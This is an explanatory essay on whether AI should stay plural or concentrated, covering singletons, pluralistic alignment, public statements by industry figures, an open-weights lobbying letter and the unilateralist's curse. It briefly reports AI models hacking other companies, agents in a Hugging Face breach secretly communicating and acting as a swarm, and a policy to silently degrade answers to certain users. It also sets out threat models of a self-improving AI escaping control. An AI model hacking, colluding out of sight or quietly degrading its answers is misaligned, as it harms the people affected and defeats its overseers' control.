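# Pluralism in AI: many developers and models, or control by a few

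## What pluralism means for AI, and what can be concentrated

Pluralism in artificial intelligence (AI) means that many independent developers, models and users shape what AI does, and none of them can dictate to the rest. Its opposite is concentrated control, where one or a few companies, governments or people decide what AI does and who may use it. Suppose everybody in a country uses the same AI assistant, run by one company. If the company makes it stop discussing a certain law or start recommending a certain bank, the change reaches every household the same day, and nobody has another assistant to check it against. In a second country, the hospital and the newspaper run different assistants, and households choose among dozens maintained by firms, universities and public bodies. A bad decision there hurts one owner's users, who can leave. But nobody can switch off all the assistants at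 once, and a safety rule that one owner adopts does not bind the others.

Some people who work on AI regard the loss of diversity as a more pressing danger than very capable AI itself. Others answer that having more developers leads to more racing and more misuse, or that nobody can separate the two dangers.

A model is the trained core of an AI system, a very large set of numerical settings (its weights) that turns a question into an answer. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its owner's service, so the owner can alter it, refuse a customer or shut it down. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and its maker cannot recall the copies. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. OpenAI, the company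 behind ChatGPT, defines it in its mission statement as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021, *How AI Fails Us*). Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human expert in nearly every field.

The extreme case of concentration is a singleton, which Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom favours a good singleton because it could end arms races and other problems that rival powers cannot solve between them. But if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad too, because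 no healthier state remains to overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form.

Under this definition, a singleton could contain many agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does. It could also arise without conquest, if all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold the same values. A thousand AI companies whose models all pursued the same ends might therefore come close to being a singleton, and counting the companies would not reveal this.

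### Four things that "diversity" can mean

Someone who calls AI diverse may mean that there are many developers, many distinct models, large differences in how those models behave, or many people who can direct them. People conflate these because they often change together, but they can also change separately.

| Arrangement | Model developers | Distinct models | Difference in behaviour | Who can direct the AI |
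|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty firms sell products that run on one company's model | One | One | Probably small | Twenty firms and their customers, within the developer's limits |
| One company's assistant takes instructions from millions of users | One | One | As much as the owner permits | Millions, within the owner's limits |
| Ten developers train models on similar data by similar methods | Ten | Ten | Possibly small | Many |
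| One company runs a team of deliberately unlike AI agents | One | One or several | Large | One company |

Suppose the twenty products are tools that employers use to screen job applications. If the underlying model misreads a certain kind of career history, all twenty may reject the same person for the same bad reason, and applying elsewhere will not help, even though the tools look like competitors. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) calls this danger algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on one model, or on models that behave alike, and so make the same mistakes.

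*Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* (Barnett, 2024), a post on an effective altruism discussion site, separates concentration of development, of service provision and of control. One developer might license its model to many companies that host it on their own servers, which would concentrate development but not service provision. Or a few hosts might serve everybody while each user decides what the AI does. Control could range from every major AI system taking orders from the US president to billions of people setting their own systems to their own tasks. In October 2024, Barnett thought that development was concentrating, that service provision was probably consolidating, and that control remained fairly diffuse.

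Barnett concludes from this that a common fear about AI presupposes concentrated control. The fear is that powerful AI systems might all, in effect, merge into one agent with one bad goal and seize power. Barnett argues that this is less plausible when many people direct their systems towards different ends, even if only a few companies made the models.

The argument works well against the idea of a single chain of command, but it is weaker against a flaw in the model itself. Users choose their tasks, but the developer instilled the dispositions that the model brings to every task, so millions of users with different tasks could all be relying on the same hidden defect. Barnett does mention fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a model to a user's purpose. Fine-tuning helps to the extent that it changes the relevant dispositions, but the owner of a closed model sets the terms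 for it.

Diversity of behaviour does not need diversity of ownership either. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that breakthroughs will come from varied teams of AI agents rather than one brilliant model. Agents with different methods search more of the possible solutions and pursue unpopular hypotheses for longer. Research on peptic ulcers shows how this can matter in human science. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause, and most researchers settled on stomach acid, but a few dissenters kept pursuing the bacterial hypothesis until evidence in the 1980s confirmed it. This is a good reason to want agents that think differently, but not a reason to want many owners, because one company could run the whole team.

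A single company can also own many different kinds of AI. Kerry and Mishra (2025), in *The myth of the monolith*, urge governments to treat AI as plural because it includes weather forecasting, protein folding and robotics as well as chatbots. They are right that these need different tests and rules, but three of their examples, Gemini, AlphaFold and GraphCast, do very different jobs and all belong to Google DeepMind.

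### The layers at which control can sit

An answer from an assistant depends on a chain of businesses, and any of them can become a bottleneck.

Chips are the bottom layer. Training and running large models takes many specialised processors, so a dominant supplier, or a government that restricts exports, can influence who gets to build a frontier model. The next layer is the cloud, the data centres whose owners rent out computing power. A cloud company can raise its prices, favour its own models or turn a customer away. Model developers, the third layer, select the data, train the model and decide what it will refuse to do. The top layer is the assistants and agents that people use. An agent is an AI system that acts for its user, for instance by sending messages or making purchases. Whoever owns this layer chooses which model runs underneath, sets the defaults and often has the only direct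 relationship with the user.

Bommasani and colleagues divide the process differently, into data creation, data curation, training, adaptation and deployment. They observe that a different organisation could handle each stage, though one large organisation might own them all. They also describe how a developer could license its model on condition that it receives data from everything others make with it. A market full of small firms building on the model would then strengthen the company that developed it.

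Korinek and Vipra treat vertical integration, where one company owns several layers, as a competition concern separate from the risk that the market tips towards one firm. A cloud company that also sells a model both supplies and competes with the other developers who rent its machines. Market shares for any one layer, which a later section covers, cannot show this.

The layer with the fewest suppliers therefore matters more than the layer with the most. Hundreds of assistants give users little independence if they all rely on two models, or if their models all run in one company's data centres. Open-weight models reduce the developer's control, since hosts and users can keep running a copy whatever the developer later decides. They do less to reduce concentration in the layers below. Bommasani and colleagues argue that release alone does not democratise access, because many people lack the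 computing power to modify a large model or even to load it.

*Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI that helps people to flourish, proposes a market in "middleware", software that sits between a general model and its users and applies a community's own norms. A parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity, and an online forum might set the strictness of the agents that operate there. This would spread decisions about values across more groups, but the developer of the base model would still decide how far any package could steer it.

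### One model for many values

Much of the research that uses the word "pluralism" is about making a single model serve people who disagree, rather than about having many developers and models. Alignment means getting AI systems to act in line with human intentions and values, and pluralistic alignment means trying to do this for many sets of values at once.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gives three exact definitions of pluralism in AI. Here, *M* stands for the model and *x* for a question, such as whether doctors should be allowed to help a patient die.

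- **Overton pluralism.** Let *W*(*x*) be the set of all reasonable answers. The model is pluralistic if *M*(*x*) = *W*(*x*), which means that it presents the whole range and does not pick one answer.
- **Steerable pluralism.** Given a perspective *a* from a permitted set *A*, the response *M*(*x*, *a*) faithfully reflects that perspective. A user who asks for a Catholic view gets one, and so does a user who asks for a utilitarian view.
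- **Distributional pluralism.** The model gives each answer as often as a reference population *G* does. If 60% of *G* would say yes, so do about 60% of the model's responses.

Each definition leaves somebody to decide matters such as which answers count as reasonable or which perspectives belong in *A*. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a developer may want to exclude some perspectives, such as hate speech, and that the choice may be subjective or arbitrary. It is also unclear who *G* should be for a product with users all over the world. *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* makes the general point that choosing a model's values is a separate question from who has legitimate authority to choose them.

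Developers have asked the public how their models should behave, but the companies decided which answers to use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to have about a thousand Americans draft principles for a model. *Positive Alignment* reports that the resulting experimental model was less biased on several social measures and performed as well as before. Yet *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) points out that Anthropic took only one of the publicly voted principles into its later models, although it acknowledged that its own list and the public's overlapped little. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people worldwide and changed parts of the document that governs its models' behaviour, but rejected other proposals, including custom political content, because of the risks. These decisions may have been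 sensible, but the participants could not overrule them.

For this reason, complete success at pluralistic alignment would still leave control with one owner. Even if users of every persuasion found the model fair, the company could still retrain it next month, narrow the set *A* or close an account. Success might even strengthen the owner's position slightly, since satisfied users have less reason to support a rival. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) makes the same distinction, contrasting most of this literature, which tries to make one AI represent diverse views better, with its own goal of a decentralised ecosystem with many different sources of authority over AI.

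Competition among owners can do some of the same work, under conditions that mathematicians can state. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) starts from an earlier result about one user and several providers, none of whom shares the user's aims. Write *u* for what the user wants and *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on for what the providers want. The condition is that

*u* = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … , with no weight *w* below zero.

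A patient who cares about both the price and the effectiveness of a treatment meets the condition if one provider's model leans towards cheap treatments and another's towards effective ones. If every provider's model leans towards expensive treatments, no mixture of their aims matches the patient's. The 2026 paper extends the result to many users with different aims. If a similar condition holds and providers can tailor their models to each user, every user does as well in equilibrium as with a fully aligned model, even though no provider is aligned with any user.

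The theorem describes an idealised market in which users freely choose which model to consult. Its result depends on providers being misaligned in different directions, so ten companies with the same bias would be no better than one. Real providers may not differ enough in this way, since *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries varied substantially more than the responses of 21 leading models.

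### From homogenization to "singleton or plural"

A 2021 report by Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University raised concerns about both sameness and concentrated power in AI. They introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that a developer trains on broad data and others adapt to many tasks. By then, researchers were adapting almost all leading language systems from a handful of such models, including Google's BERT, a trend the report called homogenization. Every system derived from a base model inherited its improvements and its flaws. Bommasani and colleagues also expected rising costs to leave development to rich start-ups, established technology giants and states, and warned that even start-ups would find it hard to keep up. That warning was too pessimistic about at least two of the start-ups they named, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are now among the leading developers.

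In their paper, published in December of the same year, Siddarth and colleagues objected to the goal itself. They argued that if researchers measure progress by how much a machine can do without people, the way to succeed is to give more and more money to fewer and fewer engineers. They criticised OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory. The three were rivals, so by this account competition between companies is not enough for pluralism when all pursue the same end by the same means. Siddarth and colleagues wanted a variety of research programmes, including ones that help people to work together.

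Lu and Van Kleek's *Model Plurality* (2024) turns the idea into a taxonomy. They look for sameness at four points in AI development: the data, the architecture (the model's internal design), the fine-tuning and the surrounding ecosystem. At each, they ask what incentives keep models alike and what might make them differ. They want fair consideration for the values people already hold, and also conditions in which new values can emerge. They doubt that adjusting the values of individual models will be enough.

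By 2026 some writers were putting the choice more starkly, as singleton or plural. In the singleton vision, the most trustworthy people build one supremely powerful AI first, and everyone's safety depends on how well they designed it. In the plural vision, safety comes from wide access to many systems that check one another, though that access also leads to accidents and misuse. Essays such as *Multipolar AI is Underrated* draw much the same contrast with the words "unipolar" and "multipolar". The contrast is useful for arguing about where AI should end up, but it describes the present less well, because a few rival companies train most of the frontier models, none of these companies is supreme, and a very large number of people use the models.

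## The case that concentrated control is the nearer danger

Some prominent people in AI go beyond preferring the plural vision and argue that control by a few is the danger to deal with first. They have no common manifesto, and they disagree about a good deal, including how capable AI will become. Between them, though, they rely on four premises:

1. Control over the most capable AI is narrowing now.
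2. Concentrated power has a long record of abuse, while AI that escapes human control has none.
3. When a single body controls a technology, nobody else can correct its errors.
4. Measures against hypothetical dangers from AGI would themselves concentrate control.

If the last premise is true, a law that keeps powerful models in a few trusted hands to prevent a disaster with AGI also makes a disaster from concentrated control more likely, so somebody has to decide which of the two to fear more. Without that premise, a government could try to guard against both at once.

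### A narrowing frontier

Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the data company Databricks, makes the fullest case that control is narrowing. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he warned in July 2026 of a "permissioned frontier". Training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, the necessary computing power is scarce, and the universities whose research made these models possible can barely get access to the best ones. So a scientist who wants to work at the frontier must join one of a few secretive laboratories. He argues that this arrangement follows from the incentives of a few organisations and individuals, and that nobody designed it.

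Konwinski cites an Anthropic policy that allowed its product to silently give worse answers to users who appeared to be training competing systems with it. Researchers objected, and Anthropic reversed the policy. The reversal suggests that criticism still works on a company with rivals, but Konwinski objects less to the policy itself than to Anthropic having "assumed the decision was theirs to make."

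In January 2026, Yann LeCun told a British parliamentary group that the biggest risk he saw in AI's future was "capture of information by a small number of companies", according to the CFA Institute's *AI Strategy After the LLM Boom* (2026). LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. He expects people to put nearly every question to an assistant they carry in their phone or glasses. A handful of American and Chinese companies would control most of what people read and hear if they owned those assistants.

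Ramez Naam, a computer scientist, investor and science fiction writer, shares the fear but not this premise. *Plural AI* (Naam, 2026) argues that language models lack the lock-in that protected operating systems, and that the cost of switching between them can stay close to zero. If that claim, which a later section tests, is right, the market will not concentrate AI by itself, and the danger comes mainly from people who would restrict AI on purpose.

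### The record of power and the record of AI

Nearly all advocates of this view appeal to history. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, wrote in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone* that hoping for benevolence from an enlightened absolute power has not led to safe or positive outcomes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further on the *Relentless* podcast, saying that every time humanity traded liberty for safety, the result was "a long-term net loss", according to News Anyway.

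Naam was born in Egypt under a dictatorship, and his father only learned how much the government had lied after moving to America and reading uncensored books. Naam quotes Pope Alexander VI, who in 1501 accepted that printing could spread useful books but concluded that the church must fully control the presses. Martin Luther later used printing to break the church's monopoly. In Naam's view, rulers often describe a threat to their own position as a threat to the public.

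LeCun made the same comparison in November 2026, when he likened Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to Ottoman rulers who banned printing in Arabic, and accused him of exaggerating dangers to stay in control. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* notes, however, that a press in Aleppo was printing Arabic by 1706 and that historians doubt some accounts of the ban.

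Altman's rule is too strong, and his own writing contains a counterexample. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, give seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests some of the credit for making cars broadly beneficial. All of these restrict somebody's liberty for the sake of safety. (Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist.)

More generally, a past record may not carry over to a new kind of technology. Zuckerberg observes that people feared each great technical advance and came out of it with more prosperity and freedom. In *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, Basu recalls the philosopher Bertrand Russell's example of a chicken with a similar record. The farmer patted it every morning until the day he wrung its neck. Naam would answer that AI belongs with the printing press, the internet and the mobile phone, not with nuclear weapons. But a press prints what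 people give it, whereas an AI agent may take actions that its user did not foresee. Naam's comparison assumes that this difference does not matter, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether it does.

The claim that runaway AI has no record is weaker still. If AI destroyed humanity, it would do so only once, so the record would be blank until then. The record is also no longer completely blank. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies on at least three recent occasions. In a breach at the AI company Hugging Face, Basu writes, hundreds of agents that were supposed to work independently found ways to communicate and began to act as a swarm. These incidents are very small compared with the history of dictatorship, but they are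 failures of control.

Basu, an economist, also points out that the only time anyone used atomic bombs in war, the United States had a monopoly on them, and that restraint took hold after the Soviet Union and a few other countries acquired them. This is evidence for having several holders of a dangerous technology, but not for giving it to everybody, which is closer to what Zuckerberg and Naam want.

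### Errors that nobody can correct

Konwinski defines safety as error correction. He argues that medicine, aviation and engineering became safer because capable people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes, so shutting most researchers out of the frontier makes a catastrophic failure more likely. Aviation is a mixed example because it also requires certification and licensed pilots. It is better evidence for open discussion of failures than for open access to the machines. Error correction also works only if people survive the errors, and those who fear superintelligence doubt that they would.

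*On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) transcribes a speech to the United Nations' Open Source Week in which LeCun argued that no AI system can be unbiased, so better engineering will not produce one assistant that suits everyone. In his view, people need many assistants for the same reason they need many newspapers, so that they can compare sources with different biases. He wants groups around the world to train a shared open model that anyone can adapt. The comparison with newspapers holds only if the assistants have different biases.

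Zuckerberg similarly argues that because people's interests conflict, any single superintelligence would have to favour some values over others and could not be benevolent to everyone. He proposes giving everybody one and letting them check each other. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he says, that person would win in court even when wrong, but if everybody had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. The example suits his argument because a court has two sides with similar tools and a judge between them. He concedes that biological and chemical weapons are harder to judge, since history offers few precedents.

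Zuckerberg makes a larger concession about AI that improves itself. Such a system might learn to get a hundred times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of power. With a little over 1% of the world's computing power, it would then have more effective intelligence than everybody else combined (100 × 1% comes to 100, against 99 for the rest). It would be a singleton that a billion personal agents could not check. Meta's essay describes two ways to prevent this. Several laboratories might reach this stage at about the same time, or companies that favour individuals might build enough computing power to compete while using most of it for people's own goals. Zuckerberg also writes that a laboratory which refuses to let its AI improve itself will fall behind, so by his account the balance of power depends on a race that no laboratory can safely leave.

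Naam asks for less. He thinks competition among several closed models is already much less risky than having only one laboratory, and that open-weight models add to the benefit. He would like developers to use their AIs to check one another's. The website Superalignment, which interviewed him, summed up the worry as "a singleton is an uncorrectable monopoly".

### Precautions that concentrate control

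Altman relies most on the argument that fear of AI could lead to concentrated control. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports an August 2026 interview in which he worried that AI might escape human control and that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling it. Fear of the first outcome could lead to the second, because people who feel "a need to protect the world" may be willing to give up a lot of liberty. Naam similarly calls the proposed solutions a risk factor for totalitarianism. LeCun told the British parliamentarians that regulating research, rather than particular uses of AI, lets large companies capture the regulator.

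In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most powerful models for all foreign nationals, citing national security, Maddyness reports. One order to one company was enough to cut off most of the world's people from those models. LeCun had also criticised Anthropic's earlier decision to give its Mythos model, which finds security flaws, only to selected companies. He granted that AI carries risks but called restriction to a select few "nothing more than a form of control".

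Even so, the premise holds for only some precautions. Limiting a model to approved customers concentrates control directly. Requiring safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, whoever makes it, does not exclude any developer, although it costs small ones more. The advocates themselves accept some central power. Altman and Pachocki want an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, and Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, can imagine periods when OpenAI would "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". Zuckerberg would give the US government early copies of unfinished models, and potentially a period of advantage over everyone else in using them.

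The advocates also differ in how high they rank the danger of concentrated control. Zuckerberg is the most explicit. Axios' *Zuckerberg* quotes him as saying he is "personally more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks that others raise.

| Advocate | Leans most on | Rank of concentrated control | View of very capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Konwinski | Control is narrowing, and errors go uncorrected | As important as misuse | Could enable "civilizational dangers" |
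| LeCun | Only diverse assistants can offset bias | The biggest risk | Human-level AI is more than two or three years off, and others overstate the dangers |
| Zuckerberg | Rivals check each other, as history recommends | Above any other specific risk | People will use superintelligence within a few years |
| Altman | Precautions concentrate control | A main worry, alongside losing control of AI | Could one day escape human control |
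| Naam | The record of power, and precautions that concentrate it | The greatest risk | An information technology, like printing |

LeCun can rank AGI low as a danger partly because he thinks it is a long way off. Zuckerberg cannot use that reason, so evidence that superintelligence was close would seriously weaken LeCun's argument but barely affect Zuckerberg's. Konwinski does not rank concentrated control above the other dangers.

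### The Open Weights letter

In July 2026 the industry began using this argument in a lobbying campaign. Moonshot, a Beijing company, launched the open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July, and some US officials responded by calling for restrictions on Chinese models. The industry replied on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

The signatories ask policymakers to keep "the frontier plural" by avoiding premature restrictions on open models. They want wider access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, and investment in shared datasets, tools and tests. They also defend distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. They argue that governments should use targeted laws against unlawful copying of closed models, without restricting distillation in general.

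Their case for pluralism is mostly economic. If many organisations can run a capable model, companies have to compete in chips, cloud services and applications as well as in models, and customers can leave a supplier without losing what they have built. The signatories add that a few closed models create single points of failure. They concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but maintain that wide access helps defenders.

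Twenty-five companies and organisations signed the letter at launch, and more than 270 had signed by 3 August. The signatories include Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google, the defence contractor Palantir, the investors Andreessen Horowitz, and non-profits such as Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI was absent at launch (Fortune, 2026) but had signed by that evening. Two days before the letter came out, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, 2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, so OpenAI's signature is weak evidence of what it believes.

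Anthropic did not sign. In a statement for the company on 27 July, Amodei replied that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He agreed that open-weight models widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He rejected the claims that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers, and he asked for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Amodei also fears concentrated power, but his main concern is that an authoritarian government could use AI to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. The signatories are concerned with how many companies will hold power over AI.

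The letter's pluralism also has a national limit, since its stated purpose is American leadership. Zuckerberg likewise supports export controls on chips, which restrict who can build frontier models in other countries. LeCun, by contrast, told the British group that neither the United States nor China should dominate.

### Power that companies already hold

Critics of corporate power rank the dangers similarly, but for different reasons. The AI Now Institute, an American policy research group, argued in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that AI is fundamentally about the concentration of power in large technology companies. In early 2023, a group of challengers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI and Inflection AI seemed ready to disrupt the market. Two years later, the leading companies were Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the last two depended on money from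 Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The institute does not consider six such rivals a plural industry. It wants people to spend less time asking whether ChatGPT is useful and more time asking whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society.

In this version of the argument, talk of AGI is itself harmful. The report's chapter on the subject calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a goal so large and vague takes priority over everything else. For example, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, dismissed the climate impact of data centres, arguing that people are not organised to solve climate change anyway, so AGI offers the better chance. By this reasoning, the promise of AGI justifies the spending, and nobody has to explain how AGI would solve climate change or supply the missing political will.

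AI Now Institute adds that talk of AGI changes who counts as an expert. Nurses have fought for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents have fought facial recognition in schools. But if AGI is about to transform everything, the people building it become the authorities on nursing and schooling too, and workers are subject to changes that others direct. The institute thinks warnings about extinction have a similar effect, since they portray the products as all-powerful and encourage a race with China.

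The vagueness of the term "AGI" suits the companies. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) calls the term a convenient way to avoid accountability while executives collect private investment and public money. AI Now cites a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defined AGI as AI able to make $100 billion in profits. The term usually refers to intelligence, so defining it by profit supports Hanna and Bender's complaint.

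The AI Now Institute's doubts about the technology have held up less well. Its report cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. It also repeats the view that large models can only reflect or remix what people have already made. Even LeCun, who thinks language models are not very smart, granted in the speech Belshaw transcribed that they can invent some new things in coding and mathematics. But the argument about power does not depend on the technology being weak. The institute recognised this when it wrote that the fight mattered "whether or not the technology even works well", and if the models do work, their owners have more power to abuse.

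AI Now's argument depends on the claim that attention to one danger takes attention from the other, which the institute supports mainly with examples. The opposite can also happen. People who fear superintelligence have proposed audits, liability and limits on laboratories, which would also constrain the companies that AI Now worries about.

### Access or ownership

Proponents of both versions oppose control by a few and distrust precautions that the leading companies design for themselves, but they disagree about who should own AI, as the dispute over the Open Weights letter shows. Scott (2026) argues in Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* that releasing a model's weights gives the public access to a corporate product without transferring ownership. Anyone may run the model, but workers and communities gain no say over the data, the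 data centres or how employers and police forces use it. Nvidia dominates the market for advanced AI chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing. All four signed the letter, and all can earn money when customers run somebody else's open model.

Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told the Associated Press that Zuckerberg is right about the importance of open-source AI, but that if everyone used systems designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if the systems were fully open. In *Maybe it's time for lots of little indie AIs to take over*, Dash (2026) hopes for many small AIs from "little responsible players" instead of another giant to rival ChatGPT.

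The Decoder points out that when Altman contrasts power in a few companies with power in people's hands, he offers wide access to AGI but does not mention competing providers. OpenAI could give everyone on Earth access to an AGI and still own every copy. Zuckerberg proposes to limit his own authority by letting Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for new models and review each release. That would move some decisions from him to the board of a company he acknowledges he controls.

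Zuckerberg, Naam and the letter's signatories would count a country with ten large AI companies that all publish their weights as a success. AI Now might not, if all ten answered only to investors and sold their models to the same employers for monitoring staff. A single publicly owned model, run by a body that voters can dismiss, could satisfy much of AI Now's demand for democratic accountability, but to Naam it would look like the state monopoly his family left behind. LeCun's shared model and Konwinski's proposed research commons fall somewhere between these two cases, because both would spread ownership as well as access.

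### Who gains from the argument

Most of the advocates stand to profit if people believe them. Meta has struggled to keep up with its closed rivals, and open release weakens them. PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in Zuckerberg's essay and none of "advertising", the source of most of Meta's revenue. Altman warns about closed power, but OpenAI keeps its most powerful models closed. Databricks, which Konwinski co-founded, signed the letter. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion from Nvidia and others to pursue an alternative to language models, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). That gives him a commercial reason to call the present approach a "monoculture". Naam has the least obvious stake, although he is an investor.

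In *The AI distraction machine*, Mulgan (2026) applies AI Now's complaint to Zuckerberg himself. He lists Zuckerberg's essay among the summer's efforts to discuss AI's profound effects while avoiding rules that would apply to the speaker.

Closed laboratories also have an interest in the debate, since they gain from scrutiny of open models. After the letter, the investor Kai-Fu Lee wrote that the companies missing from it were more interesting than the signatories, The Next Web reports. Amodei replied that a ban would shield American companies from competition, and that this had never been his aim.

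A statement that suits the speaker's company may still be true, but it adds little to the reasons offered for it. Statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight, such as Zuckerberg's admission that a self-improving system could overwhelm every rival. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November 2026 his chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that humanity might lose control of superintelligence and that the industry would probably have to leave its "default path". That warning is hard to reconcile with the view that distributing AI widely is the main thing to get right, though Wang was not ranking the two dangers.

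### Sooner, likelier or worse

"More pressing" can mean that a danger will come sooner, that it is more likely, or that it would do more harm. The case for worrying first about concentrated control is strongest on timing. A few companies already decide who may use the strongest models, and a government has cut off foreigners from two of them, whereas nobody has yet lost control of a superintelligence. But the gap may be short, since Zuckerberg expects superintelligence in the next few years, and work on precautions that take a decade to build has to start before the danger arrives.

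Likelihood is harder to compare, because concentrated control comes in degrees. Some concentration already exists. A permanent dictatorship that rests on AI is much less certain. The advocates do not estimate its probability, and when they move from the mild form to the extreme one, they rely on evidence that supports only the mild form.

On severity the ranking can reverse. Let *p*₁ be the probability of lasting concentrated control and *h*₁ the harm it would do, and let *p*₂ and *h*₂ be the same for human extinction caused by AI. Extinction is the greater expected harm when

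*p*₂*h*₂ > *p*₁*h*₁, or equivalently *h*₂/*h*₁ > *p*₁/*p*₂.

Suppose the probability is 50% for lasting concentrated control and 10% for extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Concentrated control is then five times as likely, but extinction is still the greater expected harm if it would be more than five times as bad. Many people would think it is, since the subjects of a tyranny can sometimes overthrow it. Someone who thinks AI could make a tyranny permanent would put *h*₁, the harm of concentrated control, much higher, and might still rank concentrated control first.

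Naam ranks the dangers by probability. Asked what evidence would change his preference for plural AI, he said he would have to believe that a single model, acting alone, could create a "material" risk of extinction. He gives no threshold for "material", but Hubinger's 10% would surely meet it. Naam's disagreement with those who want only a few to control the strongest models is therefore mostly about whether to believe estimates like Hubinger's.

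## The case for keeping the most capable AI in few hands

People who want to keep the most capable AI in few hands usually argue that having many developers would be worse, rather than that the few are especially wise. Rivals who are afraid of losing cut corners on safety. Each additional developer could release something dangerous or have its model's weights stolen. Three companies might agree to slow down if the danger becomes obvious, but thirty probably would not.

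People can hold this view without wanting a monopoly. In its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. The aim is to have one fewer developer racing when racing is most dangerous.

### The unilateralist's curse

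When any one member of a group can take a step that affects everybody, the most optimistic member decides, so somebody takes the step more often than is good for the group. This happens even if every member wants only the common good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) introduces the problem with an invented case in which scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a strain that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery might help others to build defences, or help someone to build a weapon. Most of the group think publication too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference.

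In the model, each of *n* agents estimates the true value of the step, *V*, which is negative if the step does harm. Each estimate has a random error, is as likely to be too low as too high, and leads the agent to go ahead if it is positive. If *V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent goes ahead by mistake about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%. The average of many estimates would be close to *V*, but only the highest estimate determines whether anyone goes ahead, and it tends to be further off when there are more agents.

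Australia's wild rabbits are a real example. In the mid-nineteenth century, many people could have introduced them and did not. In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

For AI developers, the same reasoning gives a short formula. If each of *n* developers independently makes a disastrous release with probability *p*, the chance of at least one such release is

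1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each developer has an independent 5% chance of releasing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does is 14% with three developers and 64% with twenty. A release matters more if the weights are open, because nobody can take them back. The risk of theft also grows with the number of developers, since each company that stores dangerous weights is another place to steal them from. The calculation counts only developers whose models could cause a disaster, so a thousand small firms with weak models don't change the result until their models catch up.

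Bostrom and his co-authors propose a remedy other than reducing *n*. They want agents in this position to become more reluctant to act alone. The agents could hold a majority vote and abide by it or, if they cannot communicate, each set a higher bar for acting. In one version of the model, an agent should act only if it estimates the step's value at above 0.54 when there are two agents, and above 1 when there are four. By this reasoning, twenty developers who decided together about dangerous releases could be safer than three who each decided alone.

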